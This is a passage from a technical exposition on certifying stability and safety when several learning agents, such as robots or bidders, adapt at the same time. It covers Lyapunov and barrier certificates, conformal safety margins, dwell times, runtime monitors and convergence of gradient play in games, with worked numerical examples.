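A new proof restores the allowance if it establishes a margin of the same size for the new policies. Large changes are slow because each step needs its own proof. Moving an action by 0.5 in steps of 0.005 takes 100 proofs. Zhou and colleagues needed roughly 18 minutes to train and verify a platoon of 50 vehicles. At 18 minutes per proof, the full change would take 30 hours.

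### What a Lyapunov constraint guarantees during training

The same argument appears in multi-agent reinforcement learning. Zhang, Dong and Pan (2020), in *Lyapunov-Based Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Multi-Agent Control*, start from a joint policy with a known Lyapunov function $V$ and ask when a new joint policy is stable as well. Let $s_t$ be the joint state, $s_{t+1}$ the next state under the old policy, and $a^{\text{old}}$ and $a^{\text{new}}$ the joint actions. Their condition is

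$$V(s_{t+1}) + \ell_V\,\ell_f\,\|a^{\text{new}} - a^{\text{old}}\| \le V(s_t),$$

where $\ell_V$ limits how fast $V$ changes with the state and $\ell_f$ how strongly an action affects the next state. The old policy must lower $V$ by enough to pay for the change in action. At the target there is no decrease to pay with, so the new policy must choose exactly the old action there.

The theorem requires this in every state, but Zhang, Dong and Pan point out that no training run can visit infinitely many states. Their algorithm instead adds violations in sampled states to the training loss. The function $V$ is itself a network fitted to accumulated costs, and nobody verifies it. The constraint therefore encourages stability during training without guaranteeing it, and training produces a better candidate certificate. In a task where several wheeled robots had to meet at a place that only some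 of them knew, the constraint clearly raised the success rate over 500 random starts. Turning the candidate into a certificate requires freezing all the policies and proving the inequality for the whole region, as with any other fixed policy.

A guarantee during learning requires a policy that stays fixed. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) requires a learner to verify that a state is safe before visiting it, meaning that a given policy would bring the system back to its target from there. The network has the form $V(x) = \phi(x)^\top\phi(x)$, and its layers make $V$ positive everywhere except at the target, so the learner only needs to check that $V$ decreases along the system's trajectories under that policy. The learner may explore inside the certified region because it can always return to the fixed policy.

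Richards and colleagues demonstrated the certificate on one simulated pendulum. With several agents, the certified region also depends on the other agents' policies, because those policies are part of the dynamics. If the other agents learn while the first agent explores, its old policy may no longer bring the system back to equilibrium.

### Measuring the margin from data

An agent can estimate a bound on its neighbours' behaviour from experience instead of proving one. Conformal prediction does this with few assumptions. For example, a robot could predict a pedestrian's path in each of $N$ trial runs and record the largest error in each run. The bound $q$ is the error at position $(N+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, when the errors are sorted from smallest to largest. Here $\alpha$ is a failure probability, not the barrier's $\alpha$. In a new run, the pedestrian stays within $q$ of the predicted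 path with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For $N = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is the 90th smallest error.

This holds if the new run comes from the same distribution as the old ones. But the robot uses $q$ to decide how much room to leave, and the pedestrian reacts to the robot's new path, which changes the errors. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an endogenous distribution shift. They repeat the measurement under each new policy until the process settles, and prove that it does if $L_{\text{MPC}} \cdot L_{\text{CP}} < 1$. The first factor is how strongly behaviour responds to the safety distance, and the second is how strongly the measured distance responds to behaviour. The guarantee applies only to the policy at which the process settles. In simulations with two and three agents, the method raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

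Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, obtain a guarantee for every round by adding a margin for the next policy change. They assume that changing the robot's policy from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ moves the other agents' paths by at most $\beta\,\|\pi' - \pi\|$. The radius for round $j+1$ must then satisfy

$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \beta\,\|\pi_{j+1} - \pi_j\|.$$

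This is circular, because the new policy depends on the new radius. If a change of one unit in the radius changes the policy by at most $L_U$, the condition follows from $r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j|$ with $\kappa = \beta L_U$. When $\kappa < 1$ and the measured radius is smaller than the current one, the smallest solution is

$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}.$$

For example, with $r_j = 2$, $q_j = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, the next radius is 1.33. The robot can't set the radius directly to the measured value of 1, because moving closer might make the other agents behave less predictably. The radius provably converges, up to sampling error, if $\kappa < \tfrac13$ and some radius leads to a policy that gives the same radius again.

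In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian with 1,000 runs per round, the radius settled near 0.78, and the pedestrian's path stayed within it at the target rate of 90%. When the car used each newly measured radius without the added term, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only when the radius had stopped changing, which is good evidence that the term matters.

A second simulation had one drone flying among five others whose learned policies were fixed. The first drone used a barrier function with the radius inside it,

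$$h_i = \|x - \hat y_i\| - d - r_j,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted position of drone $i$ and $d$ the collision distance. The barrier therefore adapts from round to round. The radius shrank from 8 metres to 3.82 after one round and about 1 after five, and the drone made faster progress toward its goal. This happened with $\kappa = 0.6$, outside the range that the convergence theorem covers. But every method in the comparison avoided all collisions, including those without a valid guarantee. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones, which had learned to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour. The test shows a gain in efficiency and says little about safety.

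In both simulations, the other agents react but don't learn. The constant $\beta$ describes a fixed rule for responding to the robot. If the pedestrians learn between rounds that this car always yields, the rule changes and the bound no longer applies, even if the car's policy stays the same. One could add a term for the other agents' learning, as in the margin argument, but one would have to know how fast they learn.

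The guarantee also has a confidence level for each round. If each round's measurement has a 5% chance of being misleading, the chance that at least one of 20 is misleading can be bounded by adding the individual chances. That sum is 100%, so this simple bound gives no guarantee for all 20 rounds together. A longer series needs a smaller chance per round and therefore more data.

Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, come closer to simultaneous learning. A whole team of robots updates its safety margins at once, with one margin for each class of robot, such as ground or aerial. For class $c$, the condition is

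$$r_{c} \ge q_{c} + \kappa_{c}\,\|r - r^{\text{old}}\|,$$

where $r$ lists the margins of all classes. The norm takes in every class's change, since a ground robot may behave differently when the drones leave more room. The robots compute the new margins by exchanging messages with their neighbours. If no margins satisfy all the conditions, the team returns to a set of cautious margins that it assumed to be safe from the start.

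Errors within a team are rarely independent, because one robot's mistake affects the others. Cherenson and Panagou therefore reduce each mission to one score per class. If four of five tracking robots must stay within their error bounds, the score is the fourth smallest of the five errors. The sample size is the number of missions, so adding robots to each mission doesn't increase it. A class needs at least 29 missions for 90% coverage with 95% confidence, because $0.9^{28}$ is still above 0.05.

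These robots learn one number per class and all follow the same update rule. The team also needs the sensitivities $\kappa_c$ before it updates. Nobody has such a bound for agents that retrain whole networks independently.

### Learning slowly compared with the state

So far the limits have been on how far a policy may change. For stability, a limit on the speed of change can be enough. Eslami and Yu's condition, that the decay rate must exceed the disturbance from adaptation, has a concrete form when the dynamics are linear for each fixed policy, $\dot x = A(\theta)x$. If every $A(\theta)$ is stable, the equation $A^\top P + PA = -I$ has a positive-definite solution $P(\theta)$. When $\theta$ is a single number that changes at speed $\dot\theta$, the function $V = x^\top P(\theta)x$ satisfies

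$$\dot V = -\|x\|^2 + \dot\theta\; x^\top P'(\theta)\,x \le -\big(1 - |\dot\theta|\,\|P'(\theta)\|\big)\|x\|^2.$$

The system is therefore stable if $|\dot\theta|$ stays below $1/\max\|P'\|$. *The impact of high frequency-based stability on the onset of action potentials* (2024), a paper on models of nerve cells, uses the same bound.

An example shows why some speed limit is necessary. Let two agents have one state variable each, and let $\theta$ describe their joint policy through

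$$\dot x = -x + 4\,(n\cdot x)\,e, \qquad e = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta), \quad n = (-\sin\theta, \cos\theta).$$

For every fixed $\theta$, both eigenvalues are $-1$ and the state converges. The part of the state along $n$ pushes the part along $e$, but nothing pushes back. If learning makes $\theta$ decrease steadily, the direction $n$ turns toward the old $e$ and closes the loop. At speed 2 the state grows like $e^{t}$, although every policy along the way is stable. Here $\max\|P'\| = \sqrt{20}$, so the bound certifies speeds below 0.224. The exact limit is $2 - \sqrt 3$, about 0.268, so the bound is only slightly conservative in this case. (Above 3.73 the system is stable again, because the push changes direction too quickly to build up.)

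Similar results exist for nonlinear systems. An appendix to *Selective Inhibition and Recruitment of Linear-Threshold Thalamocortical Networks* (2022) includes a converse result that a suitable function $V(x,\theta)$ exists if the system is globally exponentially stable for every fixed parameter value. Finding this function is harder than finding an ordinary certificate because the network has to take $\theta$ as an input and the verifier has to cover every value of $\theta$ as well as every state. This is infeasible for a policy with thousands of parameters unless learning changes only a few of them.

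Learners rarely change at a steady rate, and they often make large changes early and small ones later. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025), which studies a single controller for a linear system, uses a condition that fits this pattern better. In discrete time, the total change in the closed-loop matrix over any $n$ consecutive steps may be at most a constant times $\sqrt n$. With a constant of 1, that allows a total change of 10 over 100 steps and 100 over 10,000 steps. Single steps can be large, but the average change per step must fall toward zero over long periods.

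Limiting how fast the other agents learn helps less with safety than with stability. When $\theta$ changes, the time derivative of a Lyapunov function $V$ gains a term that shrinks with $V$, so the decay can offset it near the target. The derivative of a barrier function $h(x,\theta)$ gains a term $\frac{\partial h}{\partial\theta}\dot\theta$ that doesn't vanish at the edge of the safe set, where nothing offsets it. The barrier condition therefore needs a margin $m$ even when learning is slow. With $m = 0.02$ and a sensitivity $\left\|\frac{\partial h}{\partial\theta}\right\|$ of 1, $\theta$ can change by at most 0.02 per unit of time.

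### Switching between certified policies

An agent can also learn offline, have each new policy certified, and then switch to it. Every policy in use then has a proof, but switching too often can still destabilise the system. Let $V_i$ be the Lyapunov function for policy $i$, decaying at rate $\lambda$ or faster, and suppose that $V_i \le \mu V_j$ in every state for every pair of policies. If the system keeps each policy for a time $\tau$, the current function falls by a factor of at least $e^{-\lambda\tau}$, and at the switch its successor may start up to $\mu$ times higher. The product $\mu e^{-\lambda\tau}$ is below 1 if

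$$\tau > \frac{\ln\mu}{\lambda}.$$

With $\mu = 4$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ per second, the minimum dwell time is 2.8 seconds. If one function certifies all the policies, $\mu = 1$ and the agents may switch at any time.

The rule also works when only the average wait between switches is long enough. *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (Hafstein and Tanwani, 2023) states it for systems that make at most $N_0 + T/\tau$ switches in any period of length $T$, which allows short bursts of switching. Thresholds found in other ways may not work as averages. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives an example in which a minimum wait between switches ensures stability, but the same wait on average doesn't.

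When agents switch policies independently, the average time between switches matters, because two agents can switch in quick succession even if each waits between its own switches. If ten agents each wait 2.8 seconds, the joint policy may change ten times in that period. For the joint policy to average 2.8 seconds between changes, each agent has to average 28 seconds. The number of certificates grows even faster with the number of agents. The argument needs a Lyapunov function for each joint policy, and ten agents with three certified policies each have $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ joint policies.

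Learning between switches lengthens the required dwell time further, because it reduces the decay rate. In Eslami and Yu's simulated system, the required dwell time was 1.30 seconds without adaptation. It would be 2.60 seconds if adaptation cancelled half the decay, and 13 seconds if it cancelled 90%. Communication delay has the same effect in their formula, and in their simulations the required dwell time rose steadily with longer delays. When they switched rapidly between control architectures that were each stable, the system became unstable.

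A dwell-time rule can keep the system's state bounded even when the learner chooses controllers badly. In *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026), an algorithm proposes a controller from a fixed pool at each step, favouring those that have performed well. A separate filter keeps the current controller for at least $\tau$ steps before allowing a change. Suppose that, under each controller, the influence of the starting state is at most $\kappa\rho^t$ after $t$ steps. Then the state stays bounded for *any* sequence of proposals if $\tau > \log\kappa/\log(1/\rho)$. With $\kappa = 5$ and $\rho = 0.9$, this condition requires at least 16 steps.

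The constants in these formulas usually come from a model. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) instead estimates the dynamics of each operating mode from data and computes a minimum dwell time from those estimates. It guarantees that, in each period between updates, the policies it generates stabilise the system with probability at least $1 - 3\delta$, or 97% for $\delta = 0.01$.

Under a barrier function, switching to a new policy is safe only in a state where the new policy's barrier $h_j \ge 0$, and waiting doesn't guarantee that the system will reach one. Suppose two robots have a gap of 0.2 under a policy that permits it, and the new, faster policy needs a gap of at least 0.5. The old barrier doesn't require them to move apart, so they could wait forever without being able to switch safely. The designer has to add a controller that widens the gap first.

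### Checking the certificate during operation

The remaining remedy gives up proving the certificate in advance for every state. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, describe a monitor that runs beside the controller and checks the certificate only where the system might go next. The monitor repeats three steps:

1. It observes the current state.
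2. It computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a short time.
3. It has a verifier check the certificate's conditions throughout that region, and raises a warning if they fail anywhere.

A warning must leave enough time for a fail-safe, such as braking, to work. Suppose the monitor observes the system every $\varepsilon$ seconds and the fail-safe takes $H$ seconds. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor is sound if it looks $2\varepsilon + H$ seconds ahead and finishes each check in less than $\varepsilon$ seconds. As long as it raises no warning, the certificate holds for at least the next $H$ seconds. With an observation every 0.1 seconds and 0.5 seconds to stop, the monitor would look 0.7 seconds ahead.

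The region is much smaller than the whole state space. With 20 grid points per dimension, a region one tenth as wide in each direction has about 1,000 points in ten dimensions, compared with $10^{13}$ for the whole space. But the number still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For ten robots with forty state variables in total, the small region has about $10^{12}$ points, so the monitor would also have to work neighbourhood by neighbourhood.

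The monitor doesn't need access to the controller, which suits agents whose policies keep changing. But the theorem assumes that the predicted region contains the real trajectory and that the verifier's answer is correct for the real system. When the neighbours are learning, both assumptions require a bound on what they can do in the next 0.7 seconds. This bound can be much tighter than a permanent worst case because the monitor observes their current motion. If a neighbour can instantly reach any velocity up to 1.0 in either direction, it could move up to 0.7 either way in that time. If its acceleration is also at most 1.0, it will end up within about 0.25 of where its current velocity would take it.

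Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another spacecraft. It detected violations of the certificate with little extra computation. However, the test did not include neighbouring agents that were learning.

The fail-safe also needs a proof, and stopping may not be enough when other agents are around. In the two-robot example, robot 1 approaches at a speed of 1.0 and the gap is 0.4, so if robot 2 stops, robot 1 closes the gap in 0.4 seconds. Robot 2 needs a retreat that remains safe whatever robot 1 does, and it must start retreating while it still has room behind it.

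## Lyapunov functions for the learning process

A neighbour's learning disturbs the physical state, but it is also a dynamical system whose state is the policy parameters. If each agent's loss is an average over the situations it meets, the physical state drops out, leaving only the learning dynamics $\dot\theta_i = g_i(\theta)$. A Lyapunov function for this system proves that the agents' parameters settle, but not that the resulting policies are stable or safe.

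### Games and gradient play

A game consists of a set of players, the choices open to each, and a loss for each player that depends on everyone's choices. Player $i$ chooses $\theta_i$ and has the loss $\ell_i(\theta)$. As before, a joint choice $\theta^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if no player can lower its loss by changing only its own part. If a player picks from a finite list of actions, $\theta_i$ can be the probabilities of those actions, called a mixed strategy.

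In gradient play, every player moves down the gradient of its own loss, as the two learners did in the earlier example. Write $F(\theta) = (\partial\ell_1/\partial\theta_1, \dots, \partial\ell_N/\partial\theta_N)$ for the list of these gradients. The continuous version and the algorithm that a computer runs are

$$\dot\theta = -F(\theta), \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta F(\theta_k),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. At a Nash equilibrium away from the limits of the permitted range, $F(\theta^*) = 0$. Although $F$ consists of gradients, it is usually not the gradient of any single function, because each entry comes from a different loss. That is why learning in a game can go round in circles and ordinary gradient descent cannot.

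For two players with one parameter each, two inequalities decide whether a point with $F = 0$ is stable. Let $c_i = \partial^2\ell_i/\partial\theta_i^2$ be the curvature of player $i$'s loss in its own parameter, and let $k_i = \partial^2\ell_i/\partial\theta_1\partial\theta_2$ be the coupling. Close to the point, small deviations grow or shrink according to the matrix with rows $(c_1, k_1)$ and $(k_2, c_2)$, and they die out exponentially if and only if

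$$c_1 + c_2 > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad c_1c_2 > k_1k_2.$$

The point is a strict local Nash equilibrium under a different condition, that $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both positive. The earlier pair of learners with $a = 1$ and $b = 1.5$ had a Nash equilibrium that failed the second inequality. Learning can also converge to a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. In an example from Chasnov and colleagues, $c_1 = -0.4$, $c_2 = 1$, $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = -1$. Both inequalities hold, so learning converges, but to a local *maximum* of the first player's own loss. Whenever the first player moves away, the second player reacts and drives it back.

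Whether such a point is stable depends on the players' relative learning rates. If the second player's rate is $\tau$ times the first's, the first inequality becomes $c_1 + \tau c_2 > 0$, and the example is unstable for $\tau < 0.4$. Chasnov and colleagues prove that, at least when each player has one parameter, any stable point that isn't a Nash equilibrium becomes unstable at some ratio of learning rates.

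When each player has many parameters, stability depends on the eigenvalues of the whole matrix. We can still use the two-player test by restricting the matrix to one direction in each player's parameter space, which leaves a two-by-two matrix. Every eigenvalue of the full matrix is also an eigenvalue of some such restriction (allowing complex directions), so if all the restrictions are stable, the full system is too.

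These local tests prove convergence from starting points close enough to the equilibrium, but they don't establish how close is enough. To prove convergence from a given region, we need a Lyapunov function.

### When all the learners descend one function

The easiest case is a potential game, such as the original two-learner pair. A single function $\Phi$ has the same partial derivatives as the players' own losses, $\partial\Phi/\partial\theta_i = \partial\ell_i/\partial\theta_i$, so that $F = \nabla\Phi$. Along gradient play

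$$\dot\Phi = -\|\nabla\Phi\|^2,$$

and $\Phi$, minus its value at a strict minimum, is a Lyapunov function near that minimum. One can recognise such a game without knowing $\Phi$, because the matrix of derivatives of $F$ is symmetric. For two players this means $k_1 = k_2$. The second inequality above then forces $c_1$ and $c_2$ to have the same sign, so every stable point that passes the test is a Nash equilibrium.

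The potential $\Phi$ still decreases when players learn at different rates or take finite steps that are small enough. If player $i$ learns at rate $\gamma_i$, then $\dot\Phi = -\sum_i \gamma_i\|\partial\Phi/\partial\theta_i\|^2$, which is negative. If $F$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, each step of size $\eta$ lowers $\Phi$ by at least $\eta(1 - \eta L/2)\|\nabla\Phi\|^2$, so $\Phi$ decreases for any step size below $2/L$. In the original two-learner pair with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, $L = 1.5$, so the limit is 1.33, and this bound is tight.

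### Distance as a Lyapunov function

Most games have no potential. A second large class has a different simple certificate, the squared distance to the equilibrium. A game is strongly monotone if there is a $\mu > 0$ such that, for every pair of joint choices $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

$$\big(F(\theta) - F(\theta')\big)\cdot(\theta - \theta') \;\ge\; \mu\,\|\theta - \theta'\|^2.$$

When $\theta' = \theta^*$, where $F = 0$, the condition requires the players' joint move $-F(\theta)$ to point toward the equilibrium, with $\langle -F(\theta), \theta^* - \theta \rangle \ge \mu\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2$. It follows directly that in continuous time $V = \tfrac12\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2$ satisfies $\dot V \le -2\mu V$.

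The argument for the algorithm takes one more line. Suppose again that $F$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and write $e = \theta_k - \theta^*$. After one step

$$\|e - \eta F(\theta_k)\|^2 = \|e\|^2 - 2\eta\,F(\theta_k)\cdot e + \eta^2\|F(\theta_k)\|^2 \le (1 - 2\eta\mu + \eta^2L^2)\,\|e\|^2.$$

The distance therefore shrinks at every step by a factor of at most

$$\sqrt{1 - 2\eta\mu + \eta^2L^2},$$

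which is below 1 when $\eta < 2\mu/L^2$. The best choice is $\eta = \mu/L^2$, and it gives $\sqrt{1 - 1/\kappa^2}$, where $\kappa = L/\mu$ is the condition number. If the parameters have limits and a step goes past them, the player moves back to the nearest permitted point. For a convex range this never increases the distance, so the bound still holds.

In the original two-learner pair, $\mu = a - |b|$ and $L = a + |b|$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the bound is smallest at a step size of 0.22, where it is a factor of 0.943 per step. The true factor at that step size is 0.889, so cutting the distance a thousandfold takes 59 steps, compared with 118 under the bound. The gap is wider for larger steps. At $\eta = 1$ the distance halves every step, but the bound is 1.5, which is too large to show convergence.

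The bound is loose because it covers every game with the same $\mu$ and $L$, including those where the players' coupling rotates their joint state around the equilibrium. The flipped pair, in which one coupling changes sign, is one of these games. It has $\mu = a$ and $L^2 = a^2 + b^2$, so the bound equals the exact step-size limit found earlier, $2a/(a^2+b^2)$.

Under this bound, adding learners can mean many more steps. With 100 learners, each with own curvature 1 and a coupling of 0.5 to every other, $\mu$ is still 0.5, but $L = 50.5$. The best step size falls to 0.0002, and a thousandfold reduction takes about 141,000 steps by the bound. But this game has a potential, and knowing that allows a step size of 0.039, which gives the same reduction in about 350 steps.

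*Agentic Markets* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) surveys these methods for markets where programs set prices or place bids, and works through several cases that show how widely the distance function applies. One is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the players adjust their probabilities of cooperating by gradient steps, the distance to mutual defection is a Lyapunov function over the whole range of strategies. The certificate is valid, but it proves that the players converge to mutual defection, which leaves both worse off than mutual cooperation would.

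In other games, the distance to equilibrium is a Lyapunov function only near the equilibrium. Suppose two bidders compete for a prize worth 1, each pays its own bid, and each bidder's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its bid. Both bid $\tfrac12$ at equilibrium, and Bichler and colleagues certify convergence from any pair of bids within a distance of $\tfrac13$ of that point. At bids of 0.7 and 0.1, outside that range, the lower bidder gains by bidding less, and the distance at first increases. A game with two stable equilibria can't have a global certificate for either one.

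Their "spiral game" shows that the distance can fail everywhere around a stable equilibrium. Its losses are $\tfrac12x_1^2 + 4x_1x_2$ and $\tfrac14x_2^2 - x_1x_2$. The two inequalities hold, so the origin is stable, but from $(1, -1)$, or any point on the same line, the learners first move farther away. Bichler and colleagues use $V = x_1^2 + 2x_2^2$ instead, and find

$$\dot V = -2(x_1 + x_2)^2.$$

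This is zero on the whole line $x_1 = -x_2$, not just at the origin, so the proof also needs the fact that trajectories cross that line immediately rather than staying on it. LaSalle's invariance principle makes this argument precise. A heavier weight on $x_2$ makes it unnecessary. With $V = x_1^2 + 4x_2^2$, the cross terms cancel and $\dot V = -2x_1^2 - 4x_2^2$.

Strong monotonicity is a demanding assumption. Bichler and colleagues point out that even the first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, may not be monotone. When players are parameterized by neural networks, each player's loss is usually not convex in that player's weights, and then the condition fails regardless of how the players interact.

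### Circles that become spirals

At the edge of the monotone class, where $\mu = 0$, the continuous equation and the algorithm part ways. Let the first player choose $x$ to minimise $xy$ and the second choose $y$ to maximise it. This is the children's game of matching pennies, up to scale, if $x$ and $y$ measure how far each player's probability of showing heads is from one half. Continuous gradient play is

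$$\dot x = -y, \qquad \dot y = x,$$

and $\frac{d}{dt}(x^2 + y^2) = -2xy + 2xy = 0$. The players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. Since $x^2 + y^2$ never increases, it certifies that the equilibrium is stable, though not asymptotically.

Now take steps of size $\eta$. The new values are $x - \eta y$ and $y + \eta x$, and

$$(x - \eta y)^2 + (y + \eta x)^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x^2 + y^2).$$

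The circle becomes an outward spiral for every step size. With $\eta = 0.1$ the squared distance grows by 1% per step, and the distance doubles in 140 steps, after a little over two turns. With $\eta = 0.05$ the divergence is slower, and the distance takes 556 steps to double.

Shrinking the steps over time doesn't make the learners converge either. With $\eta_k = 1/k$, a standard schedule, their squared distance from the equilibrium tends to about 3.7 times its starting value, so they stay bounded but never approach the equilibrium.

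A valid Lyapunov function for the continuous equation can fail for the algorithm that approximates it. This happens when the function has no margin of decrease to offset the overshoot of each discrete step. In a strongly monotone game, the inward pull is proportional to the step size $\eta$ and the overshoot to $\eta^2$, so a small enough step always leaves a net decrease. In the $xy$ game, the pull is zero, so nothing offsets the overshoot, however small the step.

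### Smoothed best responses in zero-sum games

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, and other learning rules do converge in it. Under smoothed best response, each player moves its mixed strategy toward a softened version of its best reply. Let $\pi_i$ be player $i$'s strategy, $R_i$ its matrix of payoffs and $H$ the entropy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. With $j$ for the other player, the smoothed reply $\sigma_i$ is the strategy $\pi$ that maximises

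$$\pi\cdot R_i\pi_j + \tau H(\pi),$$

and the rule is $\dot\pi_i = \sigma_i - \pi_i$. The temperature $\tau > 0$ controls how much the players randomise. (It is not the earlier ratio of learning rates.)

A natural candidate is the total amount that the two players could still gain by switching to their smoothed replies. Because the payoffs sum to zero, the current payoffs cancel from this total, and it equals

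$$W = \sum_i \big[\sigma_i\cdot R_i\pi_j + \tau H(\sigma_i) - \tau H(\pi_i)\big].$$

$W$ is zero only when both players play their smoothed replies, and three facts show that it decreases otherwise. First, $\sigma_i$ is a maximiser, so its own movement doesn't change the bracket to first order, and the first two terms change at the rate $\sigma_i\cdot R_i(\sigma_j - \pi_j)$. Second, the products $\sigma_i\cdot R_i\sigma_j$ sum to zero over the two players because one player's gain is the other's loss, which leaves $-\sum_i\sigma_i\cdot R_i\pi_j$. Third, entropy is concave, so the last term rises at a rate of at most $\tau H(\pi_i) - \tau H(\sigma_i)$. Therefore $\dot W \le -W$, so the remaining gain shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t}$.

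Finite steps cause trouble again, for a new reason. The slope of the entropy is infinite where the probability of an action reaches zero, so $W$ can change abruptly within one step. Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games*, report that an earlier analysis with this function needed a number of steps exponential in $1/\epsilon$ to bring the players within $\epsilon$ of equilibrium. They drop the term $-\tau H(\pi_i)$. The resulting function $V$ has bounded curvature, and with payoffs between $-1$ and 1, at most $A$ actions per player and a constant step size $\beta$,

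$$V_{k+1} \le (1 - \beta)V_k + \frac{2A^2\beta^2}{\tau} + 2\beta\tau\log A.$$

The drawback is that $V$ no longer falls to zero. It is an upper bound on the players' possible gains from deviating, and it settles no higher than $2A^2\beta/\tau + 2\tau\log A$. For two actions, $\tau = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, this limit is 0.22. Halving $\tau$ alone makes it slightly worse, so the step size has to fall as well, and the number of steps needed to reach accuracy $\epsilon$ then grows like $1/\epsilon^2$, up to a logarithmic factor. If the players see only their own payoffs and not each other's strategies, the proven bound on the number of steps is a little worse than $1/\epsilon^8$. That bound may be far from tight, but at $\epsilon = 0.1$ the two rates differ by a factor of a million, ignoring constants.

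### Letting a solver find the proof

Each of these functions was found through human insight, but for an important family of learning rules a computer can find one, using a tool that control engineers built for systems with an unknown component. *A Unified Analysis of First-Order Methods for Smooth Games* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to apply this tool to games in this way. It treats the learning rule as a known linear system and the game's gradient $F$ as the unknown component. It then replaces $F$ with quadratic inequalities, called integral quadratic constraints, that every $F$ in a given class satisfies. A convergence proof that relies only on these inequalities therefore holds for the whole class.

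Gradient play shows how it works. Let $e$ be the distance vector to the equilibrium and $u = F(\theta)$. For any strongly monotone game, two quantities cannot be negative:

$$L^2\|e\|^2 - \|u\|^2 \ge 0, \qquad e\cdot u - \mu\|e\|^2 \ge 0.$$

We want to show that $\rho^2\|e\|^2 - \|e - \eta u\|^2$ can't be negative either, because then the squared distance shrinks by at least the factor $\rho^2$. It is enough to write this expression as a sum of the two known quantities with nonnegative multipliers. The multipliers $\eta^2$ and $2\eta$ do it:

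$$\rho^2\|e\|^2 - \|e - \eta u\|^2 = \eta^2\big(L^2\|e\|^2 - \|u\|^2\big) + 2\eta\big(e\cdot u - \mu\|e\|^2\big),$$

with $\rho^2 = 1 - 2\eta\mu + \eta^2L^2$. This is the earlier contraction factor, and setting $\mu = 0$ and $L = 1$ gives the $1 + \eta^2$ of the $xy$ game.

The multipliers can be found by solving a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem over matrices for which reliable solvers exist. When plain distance isn't good enough as a Lyapunov function, the same program also finds the weights of a quadratic one. For gradient play the matrix is two by two however many parameters the players have, because the certificate uses nothing about the game except $\mu$ and $L$. This certificate is therefore no harder to find for a thousand parameters than for two, whereas finding a neural certificate for a system with a thousand variables is infeasible.

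The method pays off for rules that are harder to analyse by hand. The optimistic gradient method reuses the previous gradient to anticipate the next one:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - 2\eta F(\theta_k) + \eta F(\theta_{k-1}).$$

In the $xy$ game with $\eta = 0.1$, this small change makes the squared distance shrink by about 1% per step instead of growing by 1%. For strongly monotone games, the solver's bound on the method's convergence speed was about four times better than the best bound derived by hand. Zhang, Bao and colleagues numerically obtained the first global convergence rate for negative momentum, a rule that subtracts part of the previous step.

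The faster methods rely on the game staying fixed. The two inequalities compare the current point only with the equilibrium, so they allow $F$ to change from step to step as long as the equilibrium, $\mu$ and $L$ stay the same. In that setting, Zhang, Bao and colleagues prove that a quadratic Lyapunov function cannot certify a better rate than that of gradient play for any linear rule with finite memory. The optimistic method loses its advantage because the old gradient may come from a different game. The solver finds no proof that this method converges at its usual step size, even for easy problems. Noise proportional to the gradient similarly slows the certified convergence of both faster methods to the rate of gradient play.

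A semidefinite program can also fail to certify a true rate, because its inequalities allow combinations of points and gradients that no real game produces. *Strengthening the finite characterizations of smooth min-max games* (Krivchenko, Gasnikov and Kovalev, 2026) excludes some of these combinations for two-player games in which one player minimises and the other maximises a smooth function, convex in the first player's parameters and concave in the second's. It adds two inequalities that link the function's values to its gradients. The additions make almost no difference for simultaneous gradient play. For alternating play, in which the second player responds to the first player's new parameter, the certified number of steps drops from about $\kappa^{1.385}$ to $\kappa^{1.26}$, and the proof covers a wider range of step sizes.

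Alternation, in which the players take turns, improves the algorithm itself. In the $xy$ game, it keeps $x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$ exactly constant, so for $\eta < 2$ the players move around an ellipse instead of spiralling outward. The 2026 result, by contrast, shows only that the existing algorithm is faster than earlier proofs had established.

| Learning rule | Growth in the certified number of steps | At $\kappa = 1{,}000$, ignoring constants |
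|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient play | $\kappa^2$ | 1,000,000 |
| Negative momentum | $\kappa^{1.5}$ | 32,000 |
| Alternating gradient play (min-max games) | $\kappa^{1.26}$ | 6,000 |
| Optimistic gradient | $\kappa$ | 1,000 |

The exponents for negative momentum and alternating play come from fitting curves to the solver's output, not from a formula. All four rows assume that every player runs the same rule with the same step size.

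### Certifying each learning rule separately

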